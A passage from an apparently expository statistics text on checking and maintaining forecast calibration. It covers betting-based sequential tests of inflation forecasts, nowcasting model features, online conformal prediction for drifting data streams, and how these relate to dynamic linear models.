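The difference between the signature model and TiDE was not statistically significant. Removing the Kalman filter raised the signature model's error by 8%, and adding one to the additive model lowered its error by 15%, so letting the weights drift helped even in years without a lockdown. Chronos-2 received less calendar information than the others and did worst on public holidays and in cold spells. All the models used recorded temperatures in place of weather forecasts. The study scored only single-number forecasts, so the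 calibration of its intervals is unknown.

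## Inflation: testing calibration while the forecasts are still running

Since 1997 the Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as fan charts, which show ranges of possible outcomes around a central path. Other large central banks publish less about the uncertainty in their forecasts. Economists who checked the Bank of England's early charts disagreed about whether they were calibrated. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, tested models that forecast inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, using a test that a bank can repeat every month.

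Repeating an ordinary test every month makes a false alarm increasingly likely. Suppose the forecasts are calibrated, and each month the bank tests at the 5% level whether the average of all its standardised errors so far differs from zero. The chance of at least one false alarm is 14% after five months, 37% after 100 and almost half after 470, the number of US one-month forecasts in the study. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that even a model that never changes will eventually fail such a test if testing never stops. The bank could fix an end date and test only once, but it would then have to ignore its errors for years.

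### Betting against the forecasts

*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) replaces the repeated test with a sequence of bets. A gambler who doubts the forecasts starts with a capital of 1. If the forecasts are calibrated, each probability integral transform (PIT) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each month, before the new inflation figure comes out, the gambler draws a curve over that range with a total area of 1 and stakes all the capital on it. The capital is then multiplied by the height of the curve at the new PIT.

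With uniform PITs, the average payoff equals the area under the curve, so the bet is fair whatever its shape. Statisticians call a payoff like this an e-value, meaning a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. If E_t is the payoff in month t, the capital is the running product

M_t = E_1 × E_2 × … × E_t

Large values of M_t are evidence against calibration. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, for a sequence of fair bets,

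P(M_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

This holds because no stopping rule can make fair bets profitable on average. If a gambler who starts with 1 had more than a 1% chance of reaching 100, stopping there would leave them with more than 1 on average. So a bank that rejects calibration when M_t reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long it keeps checking.

The gambler makes money only by drawing a curve that is high where the PITs tend to fall. Arnold and colleagues use the beta distribution, whose density at a PIT of z is

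E = z^(a−1) (1 − z)^(b−1) / B(a, b)

where B(a, b) is the constant that makes the area 1. If a and b are both 1, the curve is flat and the payoff is always 1. Values below 1 give a U shape, which is a bet that the forecast distributions are too narrow, and values above 1 give a hump, a bet that they are too wide. If a is larger than b, the curve leans to the right, which is a bet that the forecasts are too low. Each month the gambler estimates a and b by maximum likelihood from all the earlier PITs. The first ten months are a warm-up with no bets, because the estimates would be too erratic.

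Suppose that the ten warm-up PITs lie mostly near 0 and 1, and that the best-fitting values of a and b are both 0.5. The next four months might go as follows:

| Month | a | b | PIT | Payoff | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| 12 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 1.39 |
| 13 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 1.63 | 2.27 |
| 14 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 1.24 | 2.81 |

The PIT in month 12 is in the middle of the range, where the U-shaped curve is low, so the gambler loses 39% of the capital. The other three PITs are near the ends, where the curve is above 1, so the capital grows. If the PITs followed a beta distribution with a and b at 0.5, the forecaster's 95% intervals would cover about 80% of outcomes. The capital would grow by about 27% in a typical month and pass 100 after about a year and a half.

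In simulations with 360 forecasts, Arnold and colleagues found that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was better at detecting biased forecasts, while these bets were better at detecting distributions of the wrong width. The bets were competitive only if the simulated forecaster rejected calibration as soon as the capital crossed the threshold. Using only the final capital gave less power than the ordinary tests.

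### Forecasts several months ahead

The bets are fair only if the gambler knows nothing about the next PIT beyond what the forecaster knew. This holds for forecasts one month ahead, but longer forecasts cover overlapping periods. A surprise in March or April affects the errors of both a three-month forecast made in January for April and one made in February for May. If inflation moved as a random walk, two successive 12-month forecast errors would have a correlation of 11/12. One oil shock would push about a year of PITs towards 1, and a gambler who multiplied the payoffs from all those bets would count the same shock a dozen times.

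Arnold and colleagues therefore require only that each PIT be uniform given the PITs from at least h months earlier, where h is the forecast horizon. They split the record into h interleaved series. With a three-month horizon, the first series contains months 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second starts at month 2, and the third starts at month 3. A separate gambler bets on each series, and the evidence is the average of the gamblers' capital.

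Averaging loses a lot of power. Suppose each bet raises the capital by 5%. After 120 one-month forecasts, the capital has grown from 1 to about 350. With a 12-month horizon, the same 120 bets form 12 series of ten. Each series ends at 1.63, so their average is also 1.63. The estimates of a and b are also worse, because each gambler has only one-twelfth of the PITs. The euro-area record in the inflation study has about 165 forecasts at this horizon, or roughly 14 per series. If each gambler used ten to warm up, four would be left for betting.

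The average also needs a higher threshold. In May a bank already knows a lot about how the bet on a forecast from March for June will turn out. It could stop the test just before an expected loss, so Ville's bound doesn't apply to the average. Arnold and colleagues instead average the highest capital each gambler has reached so far and reject only when that average exceeds 2.718 × ln(h) / α. For a 1% false-alarm rate, this gives thresholds of about 299 at three months, 487 at six and 675 at twelve, compared with 100 for one-month forecasts.

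*Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024), which uses similar bets to compare forecasters, shows that the plain average is valid evidence without the penalty if the user waits h more periods before deciding. For a 12-month inflation forecast, that would delay every alarm by a year.

### Nine models in three economies

Grob and colleagues forecast the yearly rate of consumer price inflation 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. They trained each model on the first 40% of the data and re-estimated it every month. This gave 470 one-month forecasts for the United States from 1986, 305 for Switzerland from 2000 and 175 for the euro area from 2010, all ending in April 2025. The data came from 2025 releases, so they included some revisions that forecasters at the time would not have seen.

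Only one of the nine models, the dynamic factor model, is explicitly a state-space model like the DLM. It assumes that a few hidden factors drive about 20 monthly series on prices, money and interest rates. The factors are part of the state, and a Kalman filter updates them each month. The model's other parameters are fixed and estimated by maximum likelihood.

Three of the other models are vector autoregressions, which forecast each series from last month's values of all the series. Two of them have Bayesian priors that restrain the many coefficients so that they fit less noise, while the third has a diffuse prior, which leaves the coefficients unrestrained. None of the three has drifting coefficients or a hidden state. The simpler models include a no-change forecast, in which inflation stays where it is, and an autoregression that predicts the next change in inflation from the last one.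 Another model is a random forest, a machine-learning method that forecasts from past outcomes in similar conditions.

The table shows results for one-month forecasts. The p-values come from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test run on all the PITs at the end, and a value below 0.05 would reject calibration at the usual level. The capital is the highest the gambler reached.

| Model | US: p-value | US: capital | Euro area: p-value | Euro area: capital | Switzerland: p-value | Switzerland: capital |
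|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.158 | 1,870 | 0.657 | 1,210 | 0.198 | 2.1 |
| Autoregression | 0.260 | 18,200 | 0.517 | 200 | 0.109 | 1.4 |
| Vector autoregression, Normal-Wishart prior | 0.307 | 6 × 10³⁰ | 0.161 | 5 × 10²⁹ | 0.966 | 20,000 |
| Dynamic factor model | 0.097 | 97,000 | 0.815 | 19 million | 0.055 | 1.4 |
| Random forest | <0.001 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.004 | 113 | <0.001 | 12 million |

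The p-value for the factor model's US forecasts is 0.097 in the study's table and 0.97 in its text, so one is probably a misprint. Neither rejects calibration at the 5% level. The capital, however, rose to about 97,000 in the 1990s, far above the threshold of 100. In the euro area it stayed near 1 for over a decade, then began climbing in late 2022 and reached 19 million.

The euro-area result shows why the full-sample test can miss a short failure. With 175 forecasts, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects only if the distribution of the PITs differs from the uniform one by about 10 percentage points or more at some point. Even if all 24 PITs from 2022 and 2023 had been as extreme as possible, half of them at 0 and half at 1, and the rest had been perfectly uniform, the gap would have been only about 7 points. A failure confined to those two years and balanced in this way therefore could not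 have made the test reject.

Grob and colleagues describe the no-change forecast and the autoregression as surprisingly well calibrated in many settings. But at one month ahead, both exceeded the rejection threshold of 100 in the United States and the euro area. The number of tests in the study partly explains this discrepancy. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, recommend multiplying the threshold by the number of tests. Nine models in three economies make 27 one-month tests, which raises the threshold from 100 to 2,700. The rejection of the US autoregression and both rejections of the factor model still hold at the higher threshold, but the other three rejections of the simple models do not.

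### When the capital falls

In the 1990s the factor model's US forecasts were too wide, probably because the estimation data went back to 1960 and included the volatile inflation of the 1970s. The gambler learned to bet on a hump and made money. In the early 2000s the forecasts became too narrow, so the PITs moved towards 0 and 1. The gambler was still betting on a hump and lost money, even though the forecasts were badly calibrated. With a and b at 2, for example, a PIT of 0.5 pays 1.5, but a PIT of 0.02 pays only 0.12.

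When the gambler's capital falls, the forecasts have either become calibrated or become miscalibrated in a new way. To tell which, Grob and colleagues plot the PIT distribution within a period beside the gambler's curve, which is estimated from earlier data. For the factor model in the early 2000s, the gambler's curve was hump-shaped because earlier forecasts had been too wide, while the new distribution was U-shaped because the forecasts had become too narrow. They were too narrow again during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, but by then the gambler's curve was also U-shaped, so the capital rose for a while.

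Arnold and colleagues found the same pattern in wind forecasts for the German city of Schwerin. The capital passed 10 million at the end of 2011, then fell close to zero by the time the record ended in 2014 because the forecasts' bias had changed direction. The PIT histogram for the whole period looked nearly uniform because the two biases largely cancelled out. Rejecting calibration is still valid because Ville's bound covers the highest value the capital ever reaches.

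The gambler is slow to react because every past PIT gets equal weight, as past data do in an ordinary regression. After ten years of good forecasts, the estimated curve is almost flat, and a few extreme PITs barely change it. This may be why the alarm for the euro-area factor model came only in late 2022, although inflation had been surging since 2021. Or the model's intervals may have been still adequate in the first year of the surge. The bets remain fair under any rule that uses only past PITs, so a forecaster could discount old PITs when estimating a and b, as a DLM discounts old observations.

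Farran instead tests whether the distribution of the PITs has changed, whether or not it was uniform to begin with. Each new PIT gets a rank among all the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and the gambler bets on the ranks using a histogram of past results. Because nobody knows when a change will come, a new gambler starts every month with a small stake. The stake in month t is 1/(t(t + 1)), and these stakes add up to 1 over all months. Gamblers who start later have smaller stakes, which must grow more to raise an alarm. A gambler who starts in month 120 has a stake of 1/14,520, which must grow about 290,000-fold to raise an alarm at the 5% level.

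This method would raise no alarm for a model that has always been equally overconfident. Its signal also fades after a change because the new PITs gradually join the comparison group, which limits the time it has to detect the change. Farran tested it on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 forecasts before the change and 2,500 after it. A monthly inflation record would take over 200 years to supply 2,500 forecasts. The method detected changes about as often as the best standard methods, but it took much longer when the change affected only some of the inputs.

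### Overconfidence in 2008 and 2021

The vector autoregressions had the worst calibration of the main models. In the United States, the capital against them jumped at every horizon during the financial crisis, to between about 10¹⁵ and 10³⁶. In the euro area, it rose just as steeply during the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022. At the three-month horizon, the version with the Normal-Wishart prior crossed the rejection threshold by the middle of 2021. The one-month Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests rejected none of the vector autoregressions in any of the three economies.

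Much of the size of these numbers comes from the assumption of normal errors. An outcome six standard deviations below a normal forecast has a PIT of about one in a billion. A gambler betting on a U shape with a = b = 0.5 would multiply their capital by about 10,000 in that one month. This is decisive evidence that the normal distribution was wrong, but little evidence about whether the 50% or 80% intervals were well calibrated.

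The test also leaves out the worst misses. If an outcome lies more than about eight standard deviations above the forecast, the computer rounds its PIT to exactly 1. The beta distribution can't be fitted to such values, so Grob and colleagues excluded them. This removed 9% to 10% of the vector autoregressions' 12-month forecasts for the euro area.

The study's variance calculation for longer horizons probably added to the overconfidence. The vector autoregressions and the factor model forecast monthly changes in inflation, so a 12-month forecast adds up 12 predicted changes. Grob and colleagues also added up the 12 variances, which is correct only if the errors in the predicted changes are independent. Suppose each change in inflation carries over 30% of the previous one. The correct variance of the 12-month error is then 22.9 times the variance of one month's shock, but the sum of the separate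 variances is only 13.1 times that variance. The intervals would be 24% too narrow, and a nominal 95% interval would cover about 86% of outcomes, even if the forecaster knew every parameter exactly.

A DLM doesn't need this shortcut if the state includes the level of inflation as well as its changes, because the evolution equation then carries the covariances forward from month to month and the forecast variance includes them. The long-horizon results are therefore evidence against adding up variances as well as against the models. At 12 months in the euro area, the highest capital was 4 × 10²⁵ for the factor model but 2 × 10⁵ for the simple autoregression, although their average absolute errors differed by only about 11%.

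### Does a changing variance help?

Most of the models in the inflation study estimate the size of the errors from all past data, so their intervals are slow to widen or narrow when volatility changes. The stock-return models handled this by letting the observation variance change over time. Economists usually model a changing variance with stochastic volatility, in which the variance has its own equation and moves randomly from one period to the next.

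García-Albán and González-Astudillo (2026), in *Bells and Whistles of Nowcasting Models*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve Board, measure how much this helps forecasts of GDP growth. A nowcast estimates growth for a quarter before the official figure comes out, using monthly data that arrive earlier. Their Bayesian factor model uses 25 series and has four optional features:

- Stochastic volatility lets the variance of the shocks change.
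- Dynamic heterogeneity relates each series to last month's value of the common factor as well as this month's, since some series lead the business cycle and others lag behind it.
- Time-varying long-run growth lets the trend in GDP drift.
- The outlier adjustment keeps a few extreme observations from distorting the estimated variance.

Switching each feature on or off gives 16 versions of the model. Each feature's effect is the average difference within the eight pairs of versions that differ only in that feature. Most earlier studies compared one new feature with a single benchmark, which can't show whether the feature would still help alongside the others.

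The test covers the 40 quarters from 2015 to 2024. Stochastic volatility, which lets the variance change over time, improved the density and tail forecasts in some periods. The gains were clearest before the pandemic, when it lowered the squared errors, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and the quantile scores in both tails. The evidence was stronger for dynamic heterogeneity, which better describes how each series follows the business cycle. Dynamic heterogeneity lowered the squared errors by 16.8%, the CRPS by 7.6% and the score for the 90% quantile by 6.2%, so it helped more than stochastic volatility, even for the tails.

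The other two features had mixed effects. Time-varying growth lowered the squared errors by 13.3%, with a wide margin of error, but made the lower-tail scores 3% to 4% worse. The outlier adjustment, which seems well suited to a pandemic, did not improve the point or density forecasts overall. It seemed to improve the upper-tail scores during the pandemic, though that estimate was imprecise, and it made them worse afterwards.

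*Advances in Nowcasting Economic Activity*, by Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella, differs in emphasis from this result. Its factor model allows for both fat tails and series that lead or lag the cycle, and the model beat standard models and professional forecasters at predicting US GDP growth in real time. That comparison is of the whole model, so the advantage could come mostly from the leads and lags. The two papers may also handle extreme observations differently.

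The Federal Reserve study measures accuracy with scores, which combine calibration and sharpness, so a lower CRPS doesn't show whether stochastic volatility brought the intervals' coverage closer to the stated level. Running the betting test on the 16 versions would check this, but 40 quarters is a short record for that test.

### How much a few decades can show

The time a gambler needs depends on how wrong the intervals are. The table assumes that the forecasts are normal with the right centre but the wrong standard deviation, and that the gambler already knows the best curve to bet on. A gambler who has to learn the curve needs longer.

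| Stated standard deviation, as a share of the correct one | Coverage of 95% intervals | Forecasts needed for a capital of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | about 6 |
| 70% | 83% | about 28 |
| 80% | 88% | about 79 |
| 90% | 92% | about 390 |
| 120% | 98% | about 160 |

With monthly inflation forecasts, a bank would need about two years to detect that its 95% intervals cover only 83% of outcomes, and over 30 years to detect that they cover 92%. With quarterly GDP forecasts, detecting 92% coverage would take nearly a century. The Swiss factor model's capital never rose above 1.4 at the one-month horizon, but with 305 forecasts its 95% intervals could easily have a true coverage of 92%. The lack of a rejection over 305 forecasts shows only that the intervals were not badly wrong for long.

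Valentin suggests monitoring for overconfidence alone, and uses a one-sided version of the betting test on a robot's estimates of its own position. A central bank that worries mainly about overconfident forecasts could do the same, betting only that the intervals are too narrow. The test would not have raised an alarm about the factor model's US forecasts in the 1990s, when the intervals were too wide.

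Crises pose a different problem because there are few of them. Nearly all the evidence against the euro-area factor model comes from one inflation surge, which also hit the United States and Switzerland, so the three economies don't provide three independent tests. A capital of 19 million leaves no reasonable doubt that the model's intervals were too narrow during that episode, but it doesn't show how often such episodes occur. A bank would need to know that to set the right width for its 95% intervals in 2030.

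If a bank had always made its intervals wide enough for 2022, they would have been far too wide during the 2010s, and the gambler would have won by betting on a hump. The bank could instead use a variance that rises quickly once a crisis starts, but the first large miss would still fall outside the interval, and one miss of six standard deviations can be enough to reject calibration at the 1% level. A forecast distribution with heavier tails, such as a Student-t, would make that first miss less extreme in the PIT and give the bank time to widen its intervals before the evidence against them became overwhelming.

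## Drifting data streams: intervals set from past errors

Several intervals in the earlier cases failed because the model's forecast distribution was wrong. A forecaster can instead use the model only for the centre of the forecast and set the width from its past errors. If 90% of recent errors were smaller than 12 units, the next 90% interval extends 12 units on either side of the forecast. The noise can then have any distribution. The quantile regressions in the electricity case used the DLM's errors in a similar way. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the early 2000s, adds a proof of coverage. Its online versions are meant for data streams, where observations keep arriving and the process behind them may change.

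### Conformal prediction on ten errors

Suppose a forecaster fits a model to old data, then makes ten forecasts and records the size of each error, in time order: 3, 2, 6, 5, 9, 8, 14, 11, 30, 17. To get an 80% interval, the forecaster multiplies 0.8 by 11 (one more than the number of errors) and rounds the result, 8.8, up to 9. The ninth smallest error is 17, so the interval is the next forecast ± 17.

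The proof requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. When the new error is ranked with the ten old ones, it is then equally likely to take any of the 11 ranks. The outcome falls outside the interval only if the new error ranks tenth or eleventh, so coverage is 9/11, or 82%. With ten errors, a 95% interval would have to be infinite. A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 errors, and a finite 99% interval requires at least 99.

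The guarantee does not hold when the data drift. The later errors in the list above are mostly larger, and if that continues, the next error has more than a 2 in 11 chance of exceeding 17.

One repair, from *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022), is to give recent errors more weight. Suppose the weight falls by 10% for each period further back, so the latest error has weight 0.9 and the one before it 0.81. The unknown next error has weight 1 and counts as infinitely large. Errors up to 17 now have only 74% of the total weight, so the 80% interval has to extend to the next larger error, 30. The weights can't fall much faster, because at 20% per period the unknown error would have 22% of the total weight and every 80% interval would be infinite.

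Barber and colleagues also bound the loss of coverage. If the observations are independent, each period's weight is ρ times the next one's, and the last break was k periods ago, coverage is at most ρ^k below the nominal level. With ρ = 0.99, this bound is 37 percentage points 100 periods after the break and 5 points after 300. The guarantee is therefore weak just after a break.

### Moving the threshold after every outcome

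The other repair reacts to hits and misses. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start from a target miss rate α, such as 0.05 for 95% intervals. In period t the forecaster builds the interval for a working rate α_t instead, using the 1 − α_t quantile of past errors as the half-width. With err_t equal to 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, the update is

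α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where γ is the step size. If α is 0.05 and γ is 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0095, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. These movements cancel out when one outcome in 20 is a miss.

Six misses in a row would take α_t from 0.05 to below zero. The interval is then infinite and can't miss, so α_t has to rise. If α_t goes above 1, the interval is empty and must miss. These extremes keep α_t between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T periods gives

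α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ(αT − number of misses)

The left side can't be larger than max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ in either direction, so the miss rate is within

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT)

of the target. The argument makes no assumption about the data, which could even come from an opponent trying to defeat the forecaster.

The bound is loose for short records. With α_1 = 0.05, γ = 0.01 and T = 1,000, the bound is 9.6 percentage points, so 95% intervals could cover as little as 85.4% of outcomes. A step size of 0.1 lowers the bound to about 1 point, but one miss would then lower α_t from 0.05 to −0.045 and make the next nine intervals infinitely wide.

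Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 to forecast the squared daily returns of 12 stocks with 90% intervals. With a fixed α, the intervals failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis. With the update, coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range that independent misses at a 10% rate would produce. In a follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), they tuned the step size as the data arrived and bounded the coverage error over shorter periods.

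Keeping coverage on target over every short period is harder than doing so on average over the long run. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) measures how far coverage strays from a 90% target in the worst 20-period stretch of each of 4,227 daily series. With the forecasting model Prophet, ordinary conformal intervals covered 60% of outcomes overall, and coverage in the worst stretch was off by 61 points on average. The study's adaptive method covered 87% with intervals of the same typical width, and its worst stretch was off by 17 points. Even if misses were independent and occurred at the right rate, the worst stretch would be off by roughly 10 to 15 points, so little of the remaining gap is due to the method.

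A simpler version adjusts the half-width q_t directly, adding η(err_t − α) to it after each outcome. This is the online pinball-loss update from the electricity case, with a constant as the only input.

### Coverage from useless intervals

A forecaster can meet the long-run guarantee without looking at the data. Repeating a cycle of 19 infinite intervals and one empty interval gives exactly 95% coverage over every 20 periods. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes such a "Trivial Predictor" as a baseline, because a check that it passes can't be sufficient for judging intervals. These intervals are an extreme case of marginal calibration without conditional calibration, since the miss in every 20th period is predictable.

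Requiring correct coverage at every value of the inputs, called conditional coverage, would rule out this trick. But *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that if the inputs are continuous, a method can guarantee conditional coverage for every possible distribution only with intervals of infinite average length. Informative intervals with conditional coverage therefore need assumptions about the process, such as those a DLM makes.

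Forcing the long-run miss rate too close to the target can also make intervals worse. A perfect forecaster who issues 1,000 intervals at 95% expects 50 misses, with a standard deviation of about 7. A method that guarantees a count much closer to 50 has to correct for luck by widening or narrowing intervals that were already right. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows how tight the guarantee can be before this happens. If the allowed gap between the miss rate and the target after T forecasts shrinks no faster than 1/√T, a method can stay within it on any data and still do about as well as ordinary conformal prediction on stable data. If the gap must shrink faster, no method can do both. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size guarantees a gap that shrinks like 1/T, so its intervals keep fluctuating even when the data are stable.

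Their own method issues ordinary conformal intervals and overrides them only when the miss count is about to leave the allowed range. Another option is to shrink the step size over time. The threshold then settles when the data are stable, but reacts more slowly the later a break comes, as a DLM does when W is zero.

### Least squares with forgetting is a DLM

So far the model behind the forecasts has been arbitrary. Engineers who follow a changing relationship often use least squares with a forgetting factor λ, which chooses the coefficients b that minimise

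Σ λ^(t−i) (y_i − F_i′b)²

over all periods i up to t. The solution depends on the past through the weighted sum

S_t = λS_{t−1} + F_tF_t′

and each new observation moves the coefficients by S_t⁻¹F_t times the forecast error.

The stock-return case gave the precision for a DLM whose coefficients change only by drift. With a constant V it is

C_t⁻¹ = δC_{t−1}⁻¹ + F_tF_t′/V

If δ equals λ, multiplying this equation by V gives the one for S_t, so C_t = V S_t⁻¹. The DLM's gain, C_tF_t/V, is then S_t⁻¹F_t. The two methods therefore give the same coefficients and point forecasts in every period if they start from the same values.

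Lai and Bernstein (2024), in *Adaptive Kalman Filtering Developed from Recursive Least Squares Forgetting Algorithms*, show that forgetting corresponds to the same evolution variance as discounting, and derive the evolution variances for seven other versions of recursive least squares. One of these versions, covariance resetting, raises the variance of the coefficients when a criterion is met, much like the one-off increase in W at the start of the French lockdown. They also simulated a weight on a spring that sometimes hits a wall that the model leaves out. A filter whose forgetting factor dropped after each collision recovered faster than one with a fixed W.

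The two approaches can therefore share a model and differ only in their intervals. For the shop with price promotions, the forecast variance was 216 in a week with two dollars off and would have been 116 in an ordinary week, so the DLM's 95% intervals extend 29 and 21 units, respectively, on either side of the forecast. A conformal interval based on plain errors has the same width in both weeks, so it would tend to be too narrow for promotions and too wide for ordinary weeks, even with the right coverage overall.

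### Seven streams and four ways to adapt

Chrétien, Hoseini-Behbahani and Metzler (2026), in *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams*, tested which part of the forecast needs to adapt. They made three artificial streams of 2,000 observations, each with four inputs and normal noise of variance 1. The coefficients were constant in one, jumped twice in another and moved gradually in the third. The four real streams were:

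- electricity transfers between two Australian states (3,444 half-hours)
- the energy use of household appliances (3,444 ten-minute readings)
- daily bicycle rentals in a US city scheme (731 days)
- hourly fine-particle pollution in Beijing (3,444 hours)

All the methods update a linear regression after each observation. The "equal" regression weights all past data equally, like a DLM with W = 0. The "forgetting" regression has a memory of about 111 observations, which corresponds to δ = 0.991. The methods set the interval from past errors weighted equally, from past errors with more weight on recent ones, or from a moving threshold.

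The table gives the coverage of 90% intervals, followed by their average width relative to a benchmark. The benchmark recomputes an exact weighted conformal interval from the entire history, which takes up to about 18,000 times as long as the moving threshold.

| Stream | Equal regression, equal errors | Equal regression, recent errors | Forgetting regression, recent errors | Forgetting regression, moving threshold |
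|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two jumps | 84.4%, 1.51 | 89.1%, 1.72 | 90.3%, 1.01 | 87.6%, – |
| Gradual drift | 83.6%, 1.08 | 88.6%, 1.25 | 89.8%, 0.97 | 89.2%, 0.96 |
| Electricity | 87.0%, 1.14 | 89.1%, 1.16 | 89.3%, 0.98 | 89.9%, 0.99 |
| Appliances | 92.0%, 1.27 | 90.6%, 1.10 | 91.1%, 1.02 | 92.9%, 1.30 |
| Bicycles | 74.0%, 1.14 | 83.6%, 1.28 | 86.2%, 1.00 | 77.3%, 0.79 |
| Pollution | 88.3%, 1.29 | 89.9%, 1.32 | 90.0%, 1.00 | 89.4%, 1.00 |

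On the stream with constant coefficients, all four methods had coverage between 89% and 90%, and their interval widths differed by at most 2%, so forgetting did almost no harm.

Adapting only the interval was not enough under drift. Weighting recent errors more heavily brought the equally weighted regression close to 90% coverage on the stream with two jumps, but its intervals were 72% wider than the benchmark's. The slow filter in the simulated-series case had the same problem after learning V. With forgetting in the regression, the intervals on the gradually drifting stream were 3.36 and 3.30 wide, close to the 3.29 that a forecaster who knew the coefficients would need.

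Barber and colleagues had found the same ranking in 2022 on the artificial streams and the electricity data. When they shuffled the electricity records into random order, which removes any drift, coverage of the equal regression with equal errors rose from 85% to 90%, so the shortfall came from changes over time. After each jump in their simulations, the forgetting regression's intervals covered too many outcomes for a while, because the regression had already adapted to the new coefficients but its errors on data from before the jump were still widening the intervals.

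The long-run guarantee can mean little over a short record, as the bicycle stream shows. Demand was growing fast, and each miss raised the moving threshold by only 0.9% of the standard deviation of rentals in the training period. Over fewer than 600 forecasts, coverage was 13 points too low. If the largest possible error is three of those standard deviations, the guarantee for this version of the method allows a coverage gap of about 50 points after 600 forecasts. A larger step size would probably have helped, but the forecaster would have had to choose it in advance.

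Chrétien and colleagues also give two different counts of inputs for three of the real streams, such as 8 and 26 for the appliances stream. They report only one nominal level and did not include a DLM's own intervals in the comparison. The results support letting the coefficients drift, but they can't show whether conformal intervals around a drifting regression are better than the DLM's.

### A conformal threshold on a DLM

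A DLM provides information that a conformal threshold can't. It gives a full distribution, so the supermarket could read off the chance of selling more than five packets. It also simulates whole sales paths, which the shop needs to estimate the chance of running out within 14 days. Online conformal methods usually run a separate threshold for each horizon, and these thresholds don't capture how errors on different days are correlated. If the 80% and 90% levels also have separate thresholds, the 90% interval can end up narrower than the 80% interval. A DLM also helps explain the width of its intervals, because its variance divides into uncertainty about the coefficients and noise in the data.

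Conformal methods can also produce whole distributions. Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, build one from the standardised errors of a Bayesian model. But their method estimates a fixed function from exchangeable points, so its guarantee doesn't apply to a drifting series.

What conformal methods add is protection when V, W or the assumption of normal noise is wrong. A forecaster can combine the two by applying the conformal rule to standardised errors, |e_t| / √Q_t, and issuing the interval

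f_t ± q_t√Q_t

Here q_t replaces 1.96. The DLM still determines which weeks have wider intervals, but their overall width depends on past errors. For returns with the heavy tails of the Johannesburg example, q_t would settle at about 0.52 instead of 0.67 for 50% intervals, and at about 3.26 instead of 2.58 for 99% intervals. The forecaster wouldn't have to choose a Student-t distribution or its degrees of freedom.

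Standardising the errors affects coverage as well as interval width. When Gibbs and Candès stopped dividing the stock errors by the model's variance forecast, coverage swung much further from 90%, because the threshold alone had to adjust to every change in volatility.

Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein (2026), in *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions*, applied conformal prediction to a Kalman filter's intervals for the hidden state. In one simulation the filter had the wrong equation for how the state moves, and its 95% intervals missed the state 90.75% of the time. Rescaling them with conformal prediction cut this to 4.91% but made them 3.13 times as wide. Another version trained a neural network to set the interval's endpoints from the filter's mean and variance. Its intervals missed the state 4.97% of the time and were 1.30 times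 the original width. When the filter had the right model, rescaling changed the width by about 1%.

These results depend on having hundreds of example series in which the true state is known, and on the new series being exchangeable with them. A shop never observes its underlying level of demand, so it couldn't calibrate an interval for that level this way, but it can keep updating q_t for its sales forecasts because it observes its sales.

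Adjusting the threshold q_t changes only the width of the intervals. For the slow filter with V = 1 in the simulated series, q_t would settle near 3.1 instead of 1.96. Like learning V, this would fix the average coverage but not the lagging forecasts. A q_t that stays well above 1.96 is therefore a sign that the model's variances are too small.
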